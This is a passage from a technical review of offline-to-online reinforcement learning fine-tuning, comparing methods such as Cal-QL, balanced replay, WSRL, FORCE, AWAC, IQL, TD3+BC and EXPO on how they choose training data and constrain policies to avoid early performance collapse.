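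Cal-QL's analysis also assumes that none of the available Q-functions overestimates the value of the comparison policy, so it assumes pessimism instead of deriving it from the penalty. The analysed algorithm enforces the floor directly, by replacing any estimate below the reference value, and it starts from estimates of zero instead of a pretrained critic. The bound therefore does not describe the first updates after pretraining, when agents lose their starting policies.

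### Where calibration falls short

Cal-QL is still in use. The 2026 paper *FORCE* uses it in the first stage of fine-tuning a robot policy that takes images and language instructions as input. However, later comparisons have been less favourable than the original. In tests by Shin and colleagues on nine locomotion datasets, Cal-QL's scores after fine-tuning totalled 587, against 752 for TD3, a standard actor-critic method without a pessimistic penalty. They argue that Cal-QL's remaining pessimism still limits improvement.

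About three quarters of the gap came from the three random datasets, where the behaviour policy earns so little that the floor is nearly useless. But the results also depend on the set-up. Cal-QL scored 32 on HalfCheetah with random logs in these tests, compared with 104 in Nakamoto and colleagues' own tests.

Unlearning also affects methods that do not use a penalty to lower values, so pessimistic values cannot fully explain it. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) fine-tuned IQL agents on simulated locomotion tasks, and performance decreased on most of them. In a longer run on Hopper, performance dropped sharply at the start, recovered, and exceeded its initial level by the end of a million steps.

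de Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, switched to SAC after pretraining with Cal-QL. Performance dropped in three of four environments, even though the agents first collected 5,000 steps with the pretrained policy and then drew half of every batch from the log. This is a harder test than Nakamoto and colleagues set, because it removes the calibrated penalty at the switch.

They suggest that the problem lies in how the critic's values vary from one action to another, as well as in their scale. As evidence, they averaged the parameters of the pretrained and fine-tuned networks in different proportions. In the tasks where performance had dropped, the averaged policies did worse than either original, which suggests that fine-tuning may have had to pass through worse policies. They acknowledge that training need not follow a straight line between the two networks, so the drop in performance may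 have another cause.

Dong and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that the pretrained critic estimates the value of actions under the pretrained policy, while fine-tuning requires their value under a better one. Correcting the scale of these estimates would not turn them into values under the better policy.

Calibration also does not prevent failure once the agent stops training on the logged data. On a Kitchen task, *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* found that Cal-QL lost performance at first and then struggled to exceed its pretrained level, although CQL and IQL fell almost to zero and stayed there. *ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength of Cal-QL's penalty, also without further training on the logged data. Some settings reduced the early collapse in two large mazes, but none did so consistently across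 tasks. On an even larger maze, Cal-QL was the only method tested that improved meaningfully on its pretrained policy.

Cho and colleagues also looked for the kind of mistaken switch seen in the corridor. Using CQL agents fine-tuned without logs on four tasks, they counted the states in which the current critic rated the current policy's action higher but the critic from the end of fine-tuning rated the pretrained policy's action higher. If such mistakes caused the collapse, the count should rise before performance falls. The count sometimes rose without a collapse, and performance sometimes collapsed without a clear rise beforehand. The analysis used only three runs per task, and the final critic's ratings are an imperfect measure of which action is better. It is still the most direct check so far of whether misleading critic ratings precede the drop, and it found no reliable link.

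## Which data to train on once interaction begins

Calibration protected the starting policy best when logged transitions stayed in the training batches. When the agent trained only on new transitions in the Kitchen task, even Cal-QL lost performance at first. The results of fine-tuning therefore depend on the training data as well as the initial value estimates.

Lee and colleagues tried the two simplest choices of fine-tuning data on HalfCheetah. They pretrained an agent with CQL on data from a half-trained policy, then fine-tuned it with SAC. When every batch contained only new transitions, the average return dropped from about 4,500 to below 3,000. When they put logged and new transitions in one buffer and sampled uniformly, training was stable at first, but the agent improved slowly.

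The slow improvement follows from the size of the log, which has a million transitions. With a batch size of 256, the agent sees very little of its own experience for a long time:

| New transitions collected | Share of the pooled buffer | New transitions per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 9% | 23 |
| 250,000 | 20% | 51 |

If the agent discovers a faster stride after 10,000 steps, about 99% of the data it trains on still comes from the old policy. Bootstrapping also passes the new stride's value back only one step at a time, and only when the right transition appears in a batch.

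Training only on new data avoids the delay, but every target then depends on the critic's estimates for states the agent has just reached, where the critic is least reliable. The batches also contain no logged transitions to keep its other estimates from drifting.

### Balanced replay

Lee and colleagues' remedy, *balanced replay*, also keeps all transitions in one buffer, but draws each one with a probability that depends on its density ratio $w(s,a)$. New transitions tend to have high ratios. A logged transition has a high ratio if the fine-tuned agent often takes the same action in the same state.

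The density ratio is a natural weight because it turns one distribution into the other. Logged pairs occur with probability $d^{\text{off}}(s,a)$, so drawing them in proportion to $w(s,a)$ gives

$$d^{\text{off}}(s,a) \times \frac{d^{\text{on}}(s,a)}{d^{\text{off}}(s,a)} = d^{\text{on}}(s,a).$$

If the log were sampled with the correct weights, the samples would resemble the agent's own experience, except that they could not include state-action pairs missing from the log.

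A network $w_\psi$ estimates the ratio from samples of the two kinds of data. Lee and colleagues derive its loss from a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. Leaving out a constant, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{on}}\left[\log\frac{w_\psi}{1+w_\psi}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{off}}\left[\log\frac{1}{1+w_\psi}\right].$$

The first term raises the output on new pairs, and the second lowers it on logged pairs. Suppose a pair makes up 9 in every 1,000 new samples and 1 in every 1,000 logged ones. Its contribution is then proportional to $9\log\frac{w}{1+w} + \log\frac{1}{1+w}$, which is highest at $w = 9$, the correct ratio. The classifier described earlier has the same loss, with $w/(1+w)$ as the probability that a sample is new.

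Estimated ratios can be extremely large or small, so the method softens them before using them as sampling priorities:

$$\text{priority}(s,a) = \frac{w_\psi(s,a)^{1/T}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{off}}\big[w_\psi^{1/T}\big]}.$$

The *temperature* $T$ was 5 in the walking and running tasks. That setting reduces the ratios of 18 and 5,832 from the sideways pushes to 1.8 and 5.7 before the division. This keeps a few badly estimated ratios from dominating the batches, but the reweighted log then only partly resembles the new data.

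At the start of fine-tuning, the network has not been trained on any new data, so its ratios are useless. Lee and colleagues therefore give every logged transition a priority of 1 and choose the priority of the first 1,000 new transitions so that they make up 50% or 75% of the draws. With a million logged transitions and a share of 50%, each of these new transitions gets a priority of 1,000. Once a transition has appeared in a batch, the priority computed from the network replaces its initial one. Later transitions enter the buffer with the highest priority recorded so far, so the agent is likely to train on them soon.

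### How the share of old data changes

The share of logged data in the batches is not fixed in advance. On the simulated two-legged walker with random logs, the share dropped quickly, because once the robot could walk, its behavior had little in common with the random stumbling in the logs. With logs from a half-trained policy and an expert, the agent kept using logged transitions throughout fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern on HalfCheetah and Hopper.

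They also tested the selection method on robot-arm tasks with camera images, after replacing half of each log with random motions. The share of random motions in the training batches fell during fine-tuning, although the data did not label them as random.

Balanced replay did better than either training on new data alone or uniform sampling in the walking and running tasks, most clearly on Hopper and the walker. On the walker with random logs, both simpler schemes improved slowly and unstably, even with an ensemble of pessimistic critics. In the robot-arm tasks, an ensemble trained only on new data also suffered from severe distribution shift. The walking and running results are averages of only four runs per task.

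Balanced replay buffers were still in use in 2025, when Shin and colleagues used one for the fine-tuning stage of their method. The same year, Song and colleagues proposed an adaptive replay buffer that scores transitions with the action probabilities described earlier, so it needs no density-ratio network. It scores new data as well as old, which lets it favour recent experience over transitions from earlier in fine-tuning.

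### Fixed shares

Most methods keep logged and new transitions in separate buffers and fill a fixed share of each batch from the logged buffer. Cal-QL usually takes half of each batch from the log, but a quarter on the Kitchen tasks. RLPD, which trains a new agent with logged data in its batches from the start, also takes half.

With half-and-half sampling, new experience strongly influences training from the start. If the log holds a million transitions, then after 1,000 steps of interaction each new transition is sampled 1,000 times as often as each logged one. With a batch size of 256, the agent would use each of those first transitions about 128 times in the next 1,000 updates. With the pooled buffer, it would use each one about once in 4,000 updates.

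Drawing a fixed half of every batch from the log avoids errors from estimating a ratio, but the log's share doesn't fall as the agent improves. If the log contains random behavior, an agent that has learned to run still trains on random movements in half of every batch. An expert log may remain useful for a long time.

Some methods choose between logged and new data one batch at a time. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning with Classifier-Free Diffusion Generation* (2025) describes a scheme in which a batch contains new data with probability $p$ and logged data otherwise. The training loss can then include a conservative term for logged batches and omit it for new ones, so that it doesn't penalise what the agent has just discovered.

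The share of new data can also follow a schedule. *ROAD* (2026) reports that QT-Opt, a 2018 system for robot manipulation from camera images, gradually raised this share from 1% to 50%. A gradual increase gives the critic time to adjust, but practitioners have to choose its speed before they know how good the logged data or the pretrained policy is.

### Dropping the log altogether

Training on the log throughout fine-tuning takes a lot of compute when the log is large, and it may also slow learning. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues compared Cal-QL with RLPD in three environments. Cal-QL started from a pretrained agent and kept the log in its batches, yet it learned more slowly than RLPD, which started from scratch. The researchers attribute the slower learning to continued pessimistic training on old data.

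However, removing the logged data led to the collapses on the Kitchen task described earlier. The TD error stayed small on new transitions but grew on logged ones. The average Q-value of the logged state-action pairs also diverged, though less for Cal-QL than for CQL and IQL.

These errors still matter after an agent stops training on the log, because the agent may return to logged states and because it uses the same network to estimate the values of new states.

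Values of the *new* pairs also fell at the start of fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues explain this with what they call a "downward spiral":

1. The policy reaches a state that is not in the log.
2. The target for the transition into that state contains the value of the policy's next action, which pessimistic pretraining has left too low.
3. Training lowers the value of the action that led there, even if it was a good one.
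4. The lowered value then enters the target for the step before.

If the agent also keeps its pessimistic penalty, training lowers the values of all actions missing from the small new buffer even further.

Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and a good action is worth 0.9 but estimated at 0.8. It leads to a new state, where the next action is worth 1 but estimated at only 0.2. The target for the good action is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If each update replaces an estimate with its target, the good action's estimate drops from 0.8 to 0.18, and the target one step earlier becomes 0.16 instead of 0.81. If another action in the same state as the good one is correctly valued at 0.4, the actor now chooses it, and the return from that state falls by more than half.

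In the earlier calibration example, a mediocre action displaced a good one because the mediocre action's estimate rose. Here that estimate stays the same and the good action's estimate falls. Logged transitions would counteract the fall if they included similar actions leading to familiar states with higher values. Without them, the good action's estimate recovers only after rewards from new episodes have passed back through the intermediate states, and by then the policy may have changed.

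Zhou and colleagues observed the fall in values on three Kitchen tasks, with CQL, Cal-QL and IQL. The explanation fits IQL less well, because IQL has no pessimistic penalty and they describe its values as "not conservative at all". A policy that gets worse also has lower true values, so the drop in performance could have caused part of the fall in values rather than resulted from it.

### A warm-up with the pretrained policy

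Their remedy, *Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning* (WSRL), replaces the log with a small amount of data from the pretrained policy:

1. The agent starts with the pretrained actor and critic and an empty replay buffer.
2. For 5,000 steps, it acts with the pretrained policy and stores the transitions. Neither network changes during this *warm-up*.
3. It then trains with SAC on this buffer and continues to add new transitions, without any pessimistic penalty and without the log.

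The third stage makes four critic updates and one actor update per environment step. It uses ten critics and normalises the networks' activations, because frequent updates can otherwise make the value estimates unstable.

The warm-up data fall between the log and later experience in distribution. The pretrained policy that collects them mostly stays near states in the log, where the pessimistic values are not so low, so the targets in the first updates are more reasonable. The data also come from states the policy actually visits, while much of the log may cover situations that no longer matter.

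On seven AntMaze, Kitchen and Adroit tasks, WSRL clearly outperformed CQL, IQL and Cal-QL when none of the methods kept the log. The closest competitor, a version of Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning (JSRL), lets the frozen pretrained policy begin some episodes and then switches to the policy in training. It matched WSRL on Adroit but did much worse on the other tasks. WSRL was also as fast as or faster than methods that kept the log, even after Zhou and colleagues gave those methods ten critics and the same number of updates.

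### What the warm-up contributes

Without the 5,000 warm-up steps, WSRL did much worse or varied much more between runs in three environments. In one of the large mazes, its values became far too low and its TD error on logged data diverged. With the warm-up, the values stayed reasonable and the error stayed small.

A warm-up also gives the first updates more than a handful of transitions to learn from, so its benefit could come just from having more data. Zhou and colleagues tested this on two Kitchen tasks by filling the buffer with data from random actions instead. This worked barely better than no warm-up, so the source of the data matters.

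They also replaced the warm-up with 5,000 transitions drawn at random from the log. Results were similar on Adroit, slightly worse on Kitchen, and much worse on AntMaze. The maze logs cover almost every part of the maze, so few of the 5,000 transitions are likely to lie on the route the agent needs. Loading the entire log into the buffer didn't help on average and slightly slowed later learning.

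A warm-up can be too short or too long. Warm-ups of 1,000 steps sometimes led to instability or a worse final result. On one Kitchen task, 20,000 steps slowed improvement because the buffer contained a lot of data from a policy the agent was trying to improve on.

When Zhou and colleagues evaluated agents every 2,000 steps in six environments, WSRL's performance also dropped after the warm-up, though it recovered much faster than CQL's or Cal-QL's. Freezing the actor for the first 10,000 or 30,000 steps while training the critic only postponed the drop.

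"Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data", which introduced warm-start RL (WSRL), argues that no method without access to the log can avoid a drop in performance in every task, since in some tasks a tiny change in an action makes the difference between success and failure. In the paper's tests, the policy changed little in the states that WSRL visited during fine-tuning and much more in the logged states. The paper interprets this as the agent losing knowledge it does not need, such as how to cross a distant part of a maze.

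WSRL also depends on a reasonably good pretrained policy. In Adroit's ball-moving task, none of the offline methods produced a policy that succeeded more than occasionally, and WSRL learned nothing when it started from such a policy. The benefit of the pretrained critic, as opposed to the policy, also varies by task.

### The peg-insertion test

Zhou and colleagues tested WSRL on a real robot arm that had to fit a block with pegs into matching holes. The policy used images from two wrist cameras and the arm's position readings. The log contained about 17,000 transitions from an earlier training run, in which a person sometimes intervened to help the robot.

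| Agent | Training on the robot | Successful insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained with Cal-QL | None | 13 of 20 |
| WSRL | 18 minutes | 20 of 20 |
| SERL | 50 minutes | 0 of 20 |

Collecting the warm-up data took 11 of the 18 minutes, and fine-tuning took the other 7. SERL, a robot-learning system that builds on RLPD, started with an untrained policy and the same log in its buffer. It often moved the arm to positions outside the log and stopped there.

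The result shows how much time a good starting policy can save on a real machine, but not how much of that time the warm-up saves, because SERL had no pretrained policy. Zhou and colleagues report that, without human intervention, SERL needs more than an hour to learn the task, so the comparison ended before it would normally succeed.

### Warm-up data and logged data together

FORCE, the 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues, combines a warm-up with the logged data to fine-tune large robot policies known as *vision-language-action models*. These models usually learn by imitation, so the quality of the demonstrations limits their performance.

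After pretraining with Cal-QL, Zhang and colleagues combine the robot's own trial runs with the demonstrations. They continue to train the critic on the combined data with Cal-QL's penalty, so that its calibrated values also cover the states the robot's policy visits. The actor trains on the same data but imitates only the successful attempts. WSRL, in contrast, keeps both networks fixed during the warm-up and then trains them without the logged data.

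In the final stage, FORCE draws equally from two buffers. One contains the demonstrations and all successful new attempts, and the other contains every new attempt. Because new successes enter both buffers, the agent trains on them more often than on failures. The critic now trains without the penalty.

The actor also uses a value filter. For each state from the second buffer, it proposes 20 actions and the critic scores them. If the recorded action scores at least as high as the average proposal, the actor imitates the recorded action. Otherwise, it imitates the proposals that scored above average. The filter helps only to the extent that the critic ranks actions correctly, which is one reason to prepare the critic before relying on it.

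Zhang and colleagues measured how many environment steps the agent needed to reach 80% success in four simulated tasks:

| Task | Full method | Without warm-up | Without warm-up or value filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two cubes | 18,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Pick up a cube | 12,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 |
| Push a cube | 4,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Place a sphere | 20,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

The full method needed 13,500 steps on average, about a third fewer than the 20,000 it needed without the warm-up. If these counts leave out the warm-up trials, the real reduction is smaller. Across six simulated tasks, FORCE reached an average success rate of 82%, compared with 71% for the best earlier method and 45% for Cal-QL, all starting from the same type of pretrained model.

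Zhang and colleagues trained a separate policy on a real robot arm for each of six tasks, including inserting a USB plug and wiping a whiteboard, with 50 demonstrations per task. After 20 to 40 minutes of online training per task, the average success rate rose from 48.3% to 98.3%, and successful policies also worked faster. The only other method tested was plain imitation, which succeeded 45% of the time, so the robot results do not show how much the warm-up or the mixture of data contributed.

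### When the policy is better than the log

WSRL does well without training on the logged data during interaction, but other methods fail when they drop it. Li and colleagues reproduced this conflict with two tasks. WSRL far outperformed RLPD, which keeps training on the logged data, in a large maze, but did far worse than RLPD on Adroit's ball-moving task.

They explain the difference by comparing the average return of the pretrained policy with that of the logged episodes. In the maze, the logged episodes reached the goal about 10% of the time, and a policy pretrained with Cal-QL reached it about 25% of the time. In the ball-moving task, every logged episode succeeded, but the pretrained policy succeeded only 1% of the time. Fine-tuning should preserve whichever of the two is better. The comparison gives three *regimes*: the policy is better than the dataset, about equal to it, or worse.

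The regime depends on the training method as well as the dataset. On one Kitchen dataset with an average score of 0.59, Cal-QL's policy scored 0.76, while the policy from ReBRAC, an offline method that penalises departures from the logged actions, scored 0.13. By this rule, the Cal-QL agent should rely on its policy and the ReBRAC agent on the logged data.

Li and colleagues tested the rule on 21 datasets with three pretraining methods, which gives 63 settings. In each setting they compared two groups of fine-tuning methods:

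- Policy-centred methods either begin with a 5,000-step warm-up or keep the restrictions from pretraining. They train only on new data.
- Data-centred methods draw half of every batch from the log. One version keeps the pretrained networks and the other resets them to random values.

The comparison uses the better method from each group. The table shows which group did better over the last 50,000 of 500,000 steps in most tasks, with ten runs per setting.

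| Starting point | Policy-centred better | No clear difference | Data-centred better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy better than dataset | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Policy worse than dataset | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 of the 63 settings. It predicted the opposite of the result in only 3, and in the other 15 either the prediction or the result was a tie. Always choosing the policy-centred group would have been right in 27 settings, so comparing returns makes the choice much more accurate. The rule predicts a tie in the middle row. Only 2 of the 8 settings there were ties, though the average difference was below 0.1 in 6 of the 8.

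The count depends somewhat on the margin used for "about equal". Li and colleagues used 0.05, on a scale where 1 is roughly expert performance. The rule was right in 46 settings with no margin and in 37 with a margin of 0.1.

They also tried to identify the regime without running the policy, by comparing the pretrained critic's values with the returns in the log. This comparison identified the regime correctly in only 32 settings and predicted the opposite of the result in 19. A critic trained on narrow data evidently estimates the value of its own policy poorly. Running the policy for some trial episodes is more informative, but it requires some interaction.

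The rule predicts which group contains the better method, but not which method in that group to choose. Average return is also a crude measure of a log's usefulness, because a log full of failures may cover routes that a new policy needs. Li and colleagues suggest adding coverage to the comparison in future work.

### TD errors and early drops in the three regimes

Li and colleagues examined the critic to explain these results. In their two earlier examples, the Q-values on logged data diverged only where the policy was worse than the dataset. On newly collected data, agents that began with a warm-up and dropped the log had a lower TD error in both regimes than agents that drew half their training data from the log. Dropping the log therefore helped the critic fit new experience in both cases, but in one of them it also destroyed estimates that the agent still needed.

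The amount of reward in the new data may explain part of the difference. If an episode of the ball-moving task lasts 200 steps, a 5,000-step warm-up contains 25 episodes. A policy that succeeds 1% of the time then has a 22% chance of at least one success, while the log contains only successes. In the maze, the same policy-centred approach produces successes from the start. Diverging values accompany poor fine-tuning in these settings, but the measurements do not separate the effect of the divergence from that of the lack of rewards.

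The best choice also depends on how long fine-tuning lasts. The table takes the better of the policy and the dataset as a baseline, and shows the average drop below it and the average gain above it. A negative gain means that even the agent's best score stayed below the baseline.

| Fine-tuning method | Policy better: largest drop in 50,000 steps | Policy better: gain by 50,000 steps | Policy better: gain by 500,000 steps | Policy worse: gain by 50,000 steps | Policy worse: gain by 500,000 steps |
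|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.43 | −0.47 | −0.22 |
| With warm-up | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.47 | −0.46 | −0.18 |
| With pretraining restrictions | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.32 | −0.51 | −0.39 |
| With half logged data | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.42 | −0.40 | 0.02 |
| With half logged data, networks reset | 0.62 | −0.03 | 0.40 | −0.42 | 0.10 |
| With half logged data and restrictions | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 | −0.37 | −0.17 |

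When the policy was worse than the dataset, the most cautious combination performed best after 50,000 steps, but resetting the networks performed best after 500,000. A robot that can practise for only an hour may therefore need a different method from a simulated agent with no such limit.

The warm-up reduced the largest early drop only from 0.35 to 0.33, a much smaller effect than Zhou and colleagues' ablation suggests. Li and colleagues made one update per environment step, while WSRL makes four critic updates per step and uses ten critics, so WSRL may depend on frequent updates to make good use of the warm-up data. The averages also cover very different tasks and may hide large effects in some of them. But on this evidence, 5,000 steps of data from the pretrained policy do not prevent its performance from falling, and combining logged data with the pretraining restrictions protects it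 much better.

### Similar data and useful data

Li and colleagues' data-centred methods always took half of each batch from the log, so the study does not show whether an adaptive share would work in all three regimes. Balanced replay seems suited to adapting the share, because it uses less of the log when a random policy produced it and more when an expert did. But it selects transitions by their similarity to the agent's current behaviour, which does not always make them useful.

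Lee and colleagues' expert log was relevant to an agent that could already walk well. In the ball-moving task, however, the pretrained policy almost always fails, so its experience has little in common with the later stages of a successful episode. Logged transitions from those stages would have a low density ratio, and balanced replay would favour the agent's own failures over the only examples of success, a preference that the temperature weakens but does not reverse.

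*ROAD* makes the related criticism that methods that look for near-on-policy data treat the log as extra online experience, leaving much of its information about the environment unused. *ROAD* instead adapts the mixture of logged and online data through *bi-level optimisation*, in which one optimisation problem contains another.

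## Limiting how far the policy moves from the data

The choice of training data determines which transitions the critic learns from, but the policy still chooses the next action $a'$ in every target. If the policy stays near actions the critic was trained on, fewer unreliable estimates enter the targets. However, as in Kumar and colleagues' bound, this limit can also rule out better actions.

### AWAC: imitating the better actions

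Early offline methods such as BEAR train a separate model of the behaviour policy and keep the actor close to it. On HalfCheetah, Nair and colleagues found that this model fitted the data worse and worse as new transitions arrived. They suspect that comparing the actor with an inaccurate model makes the constraint too strict. When they loosened BEAR's constraint, performance dipped at the start of fine-tuning, as it did with SAC.

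AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic) needs no such model. The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is the value of an action minus the average value of the policy's actions in that state. AWAC looks for the policy with the highest advantage whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ stays below a limit. This divergence is infinite if the new policy ever takes an action that $\pi_\beta$ never takes. The solution is

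$$\pi^*(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\lambda\big),$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ means a looser constraint. To approximate it, the actor imitates actions from the replay buffer, each with weight $\exp(A/\lambda)$.

In the can task, suppose the sideways push makes up 5% of the logged actions in some state and is worth 0.3 more than the usual move. With $\lambda = 1$, the policy pushes 7% of the time, which is close to plain imitation. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the push gets 20 times the weight of the usual move, and the policy pushes 51% of the time. An action missing from the buffer gets no weight, even if the critic's value estimate for it is high.

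During fine-tuning, $\pi_\beta$ describes everything in the buffer, so the constraint changes as new data is added. If the buffer contained only the improved policy's actions, the next update would raise the share of pushes from 51% to about 95%. But if 10,000 new transitions are added to a million logged ones, the share rises only to 54%. A large log can therefore make AWAC improve slowly even when the critic is right.

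AWAC's critic still computes its target with an action drawn from the current policy. The actor is a neural network that outputs a normal distribution, so it gives some probability to actions that are near or between the logged ones but don't appear in the data. The critic's estimates for these actions enter its targets. The exponential weighting also magnifies errors in the estimated values of logged actions. At $\lambda = 0.1$, overestimating an action's value by 0.3 makes its weight about 20 times too large.

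In simulation, AWAC learned to turn a pen with a robot hand in 120,000 steps, equivalent to 20 minutes of practice. Nair and colleagues also tested it on three real robots, which had to turn a valve, open a drawer and reposition an object. It improved steadily on all three, while versions of SAC given the same data improved slowly or not at all. Nair and colleagues say that choosing the strength of the constraint is still difficult.

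### IQL: targets without unlogged actions

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, remove the policy's action from the target altogether. IQL trains a second network, $V_\psi(s)$, to estimate how good the better logged actions are in a state, and the critic uses that estimate:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V_\psi(s') - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

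An ordinary squared loss would make $V_\psi$ the average value of the logged actions. IQL uses an asymmetric one:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2\Big], \qquad u = Q_{\bar\theta}(s,a) - V_\psi(s).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when the action is worth less than $V_\psi(s)$ and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.9$, an action better than the current estimate counts nine times as much as a worse one. The value that minimises this loss is called the *$\tau$-expectile*. It equals the average at $\tau = 0.5$ and approaches the highest value among the logged actions as $\tau$ approaches 1.

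Suppose that a state's logged actions are worth either 1 or 0. The expectile depends on how common the good action is:

| $\tau$ | Good action in 80% of the data | Good action in 5% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

IQL needs a high $\tau$ to learn from a good action that is rare in the log, but Kostrikov and colleagues note that a higher $\tau$ also makes the optimisation harder. They used 0.9 for AntMaze and 0.7 for locomotion. They also tested a small maze with a log of one optimal walk and 99 random ones. When a critic learned the average value of the logged behaviour, its estimates stopped reflecting the goal a short distance away from it, while IQL with $\tau = 0.95$ came close to the correct values.

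IQL uses a separate network $V_\psi$ so that lucky transitions do not inflate the value estimate. If an action leads to a good state only half the time, an expectile taken directly over the targets would give the good outcomes more weight than the bad ones. IQL first averages over outcomes in $Q_\theta$ and then takes the expectile over actions only.

The actor learns by weighted imitation, much as in AWAC, but does not affect the critic's targets. Errors can still arise in other ways. The expectile gives more weight to logged actions whose values happen to be overestimated. During fine-tuning, a new transition may lead to a state where $V_\psi$ has no training data yet, although the agent's next action usually provides some. The actor can also output unlogged actions when it runs, even though no target ever contains their values.

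Kostrikov and colleagues fine-tuned agents for a million steps on six mazes and three robot-hand tasks. IQL's average score rose from 45 to 66, and AWAC's from 17 to 23. AWAC stayed at or near zero on the four larger mazes, which they attribute to its much weaker starting policies. IQL improved more slowly than Cal-QL in the later 11-task comparison.

### TD3+BC: a penalty for leaving the log

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add one term to the actor update of TD3. BC stands for behaviour cloning, another name for imitation. The actor maximises

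$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\Big].$$

The squared term pulls the policy's action towards the logged one. A larger $\lambda$ gives the critic more influence. *SelfBC* (2024) explains that the method also normalises the Q-values so that one setting works across datasets.

Suppose the logged motion command is 0.3 and the critic's value rises by 0.4 for each unit of the command. With $\lambda = 1$, the best trade-off between the critic's value and the squared penalty is a command of $0.3 + 0.4/2 = 0.5$. If the true value falls in that direction, the policy still moves by 0.2, and it would move further if the critic's estimate rose more steeply. The penalty therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on how far the policy can move from the data. If the log contains several different commands for the same state, the squared term pulls the policy towards their average,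 which may be a command nobody used.

As in TD3, the critic's target uses the current policy's action with a little random noise, and the lower of two critics' estimates. Every target therefore uses an unlogged action, but these actions tend to be close to logged ones.

In Kostrikov and colleagues' comparison of offline training, TD3+BC nearly matched IQL on nine locomotion datasets, averaging 75 against 77, but averaged only 27 against IQL's 63 on six maze datasets. Fujimoto and Gu found that the performance of policies trained offline, including their own, varied much more from one episode to the next than that of policies trained by interaction, and they suspect distribution shift is the cause. A penalty on actions in logged states doesn't train the policy to act well once it reaches an unlogged state.

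### EXPO: small edits to a base policy

Many robot policies are *diffusion policies*, which start from random noise and turn it into an action over many small steps. They can represent two ways around an obstacle without averaging them. However, training one to score well under a critic requires passing the critic's gradient back through all those steps, which is often unstable.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EXPO*, therefore train the base policy only by imitation and add a small second network, the edit policy. In each state, the agent chooses an action as follows:

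1. The base policy proposes $N$ actions $a_1, \dots, a_N$.
2. The edit policy adds a correction $\hat a_i$ to each proposal. Every component of the correction lies between $-\beta$ and $\beta$.
3. The agent takes whichever of the $2N$ original and edited actions has the highest Q-value.

Training adjusts the edit policy so that the edited actions $a_i + \hat a_i$ score well, with a bonus for variety. $\beta$ ranges from about 0.05 to 0.7, depending on how much exploration a task needs.

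The critic's target uses the same selection in the next state, so unlogged actions can enter it, but only within $\beta$ of an action the base policy would take. Within that range, the selection favours overestimates. With $N = 5$ there are ten candidates, as in the earlier example of ten equally good actions. But edited actions lie close to the originals, so their errors are probably similar and the overestimation is probably smaller than in that example.

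The range also moves, because the base policy keeps imitating actions from the replay buffer, including those the agent chose itself. Over time, an agent with $\beta = 0.05$ can therefore move much further than 0.05 from the logged actions, but only through actions it has tried.

The agent picks the best-rated candidate each time, so a change in the critic affects its behaviour immediately, without waiting for a slow actor update. Dong and colleagues found this selection crucial for fast learning, both when acting and when computing the target. New errors in the critic also take effect immediately, which makes the size of $\beta$ important. On 12 tasks, EXPO needed up to two to three times less data than earlier methods on average. A later study uses EXPO to test whether pretraining the critic helps.

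### Stable but slow

AWAC, IQL and TD3+BC kept their starting performance on Nakamoto and colleagues' pick-and-place task but improved slowly. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared AWAC, IQL and InAC with an agent that pretrained with InAC and then switched to SAC. They tested on HalfCheetah, Hopper and the simulated walker, with policies trained on expert data, data from half-trained policies, and mixed data.

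InAC constrains the policy to actions in the log without favouring the common ones. Its ideal policy gives each logged action a probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is now a temperature, and gives all other actions zero probability. In the can example, a temperature of 0.1 would give the push a probability of 95%, compared with 51% under AWAC.

All three constrained methods largely avoided a drop in performance, and InAC generally did best. It was much more stable than SAC when starting from near-optimal policies but fell behind when starting from mediocre ones. IQL protected its starting policy least well, but Wang and colleagues' pseudocode for it trains $V_\psi$ on actions drawn from the policy, whereas the original uses logged actions. If their code did the same, their version lacked IQL's main safeguard.

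### How far performance falls

Wang and colleagues measure degradation as the worst return during fine-tuning relative to the starting return. If $p_0$ is the starting return and $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are the later ones, it is

$$\frac{\min(p_1,p_2,\dots)-p_0}{p_0}.$$

An agent that starts at 100 and drops as low as 40 scores −0.6, even if it later reaches 150. The measure suits applications where a temporary failure matters, such as a hospital heating system that has to keep patients comfortable while it learns to save energy. But one unlucky episode can determine the result.

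After the switch from InAC to SAC, performance on HalfCheetah fell more for agents with better starting policies. On Hopper and the walker, all agents fell to nearly random performance and took a long time to recover, but they eventually did better than SAC agents trained from scratch.

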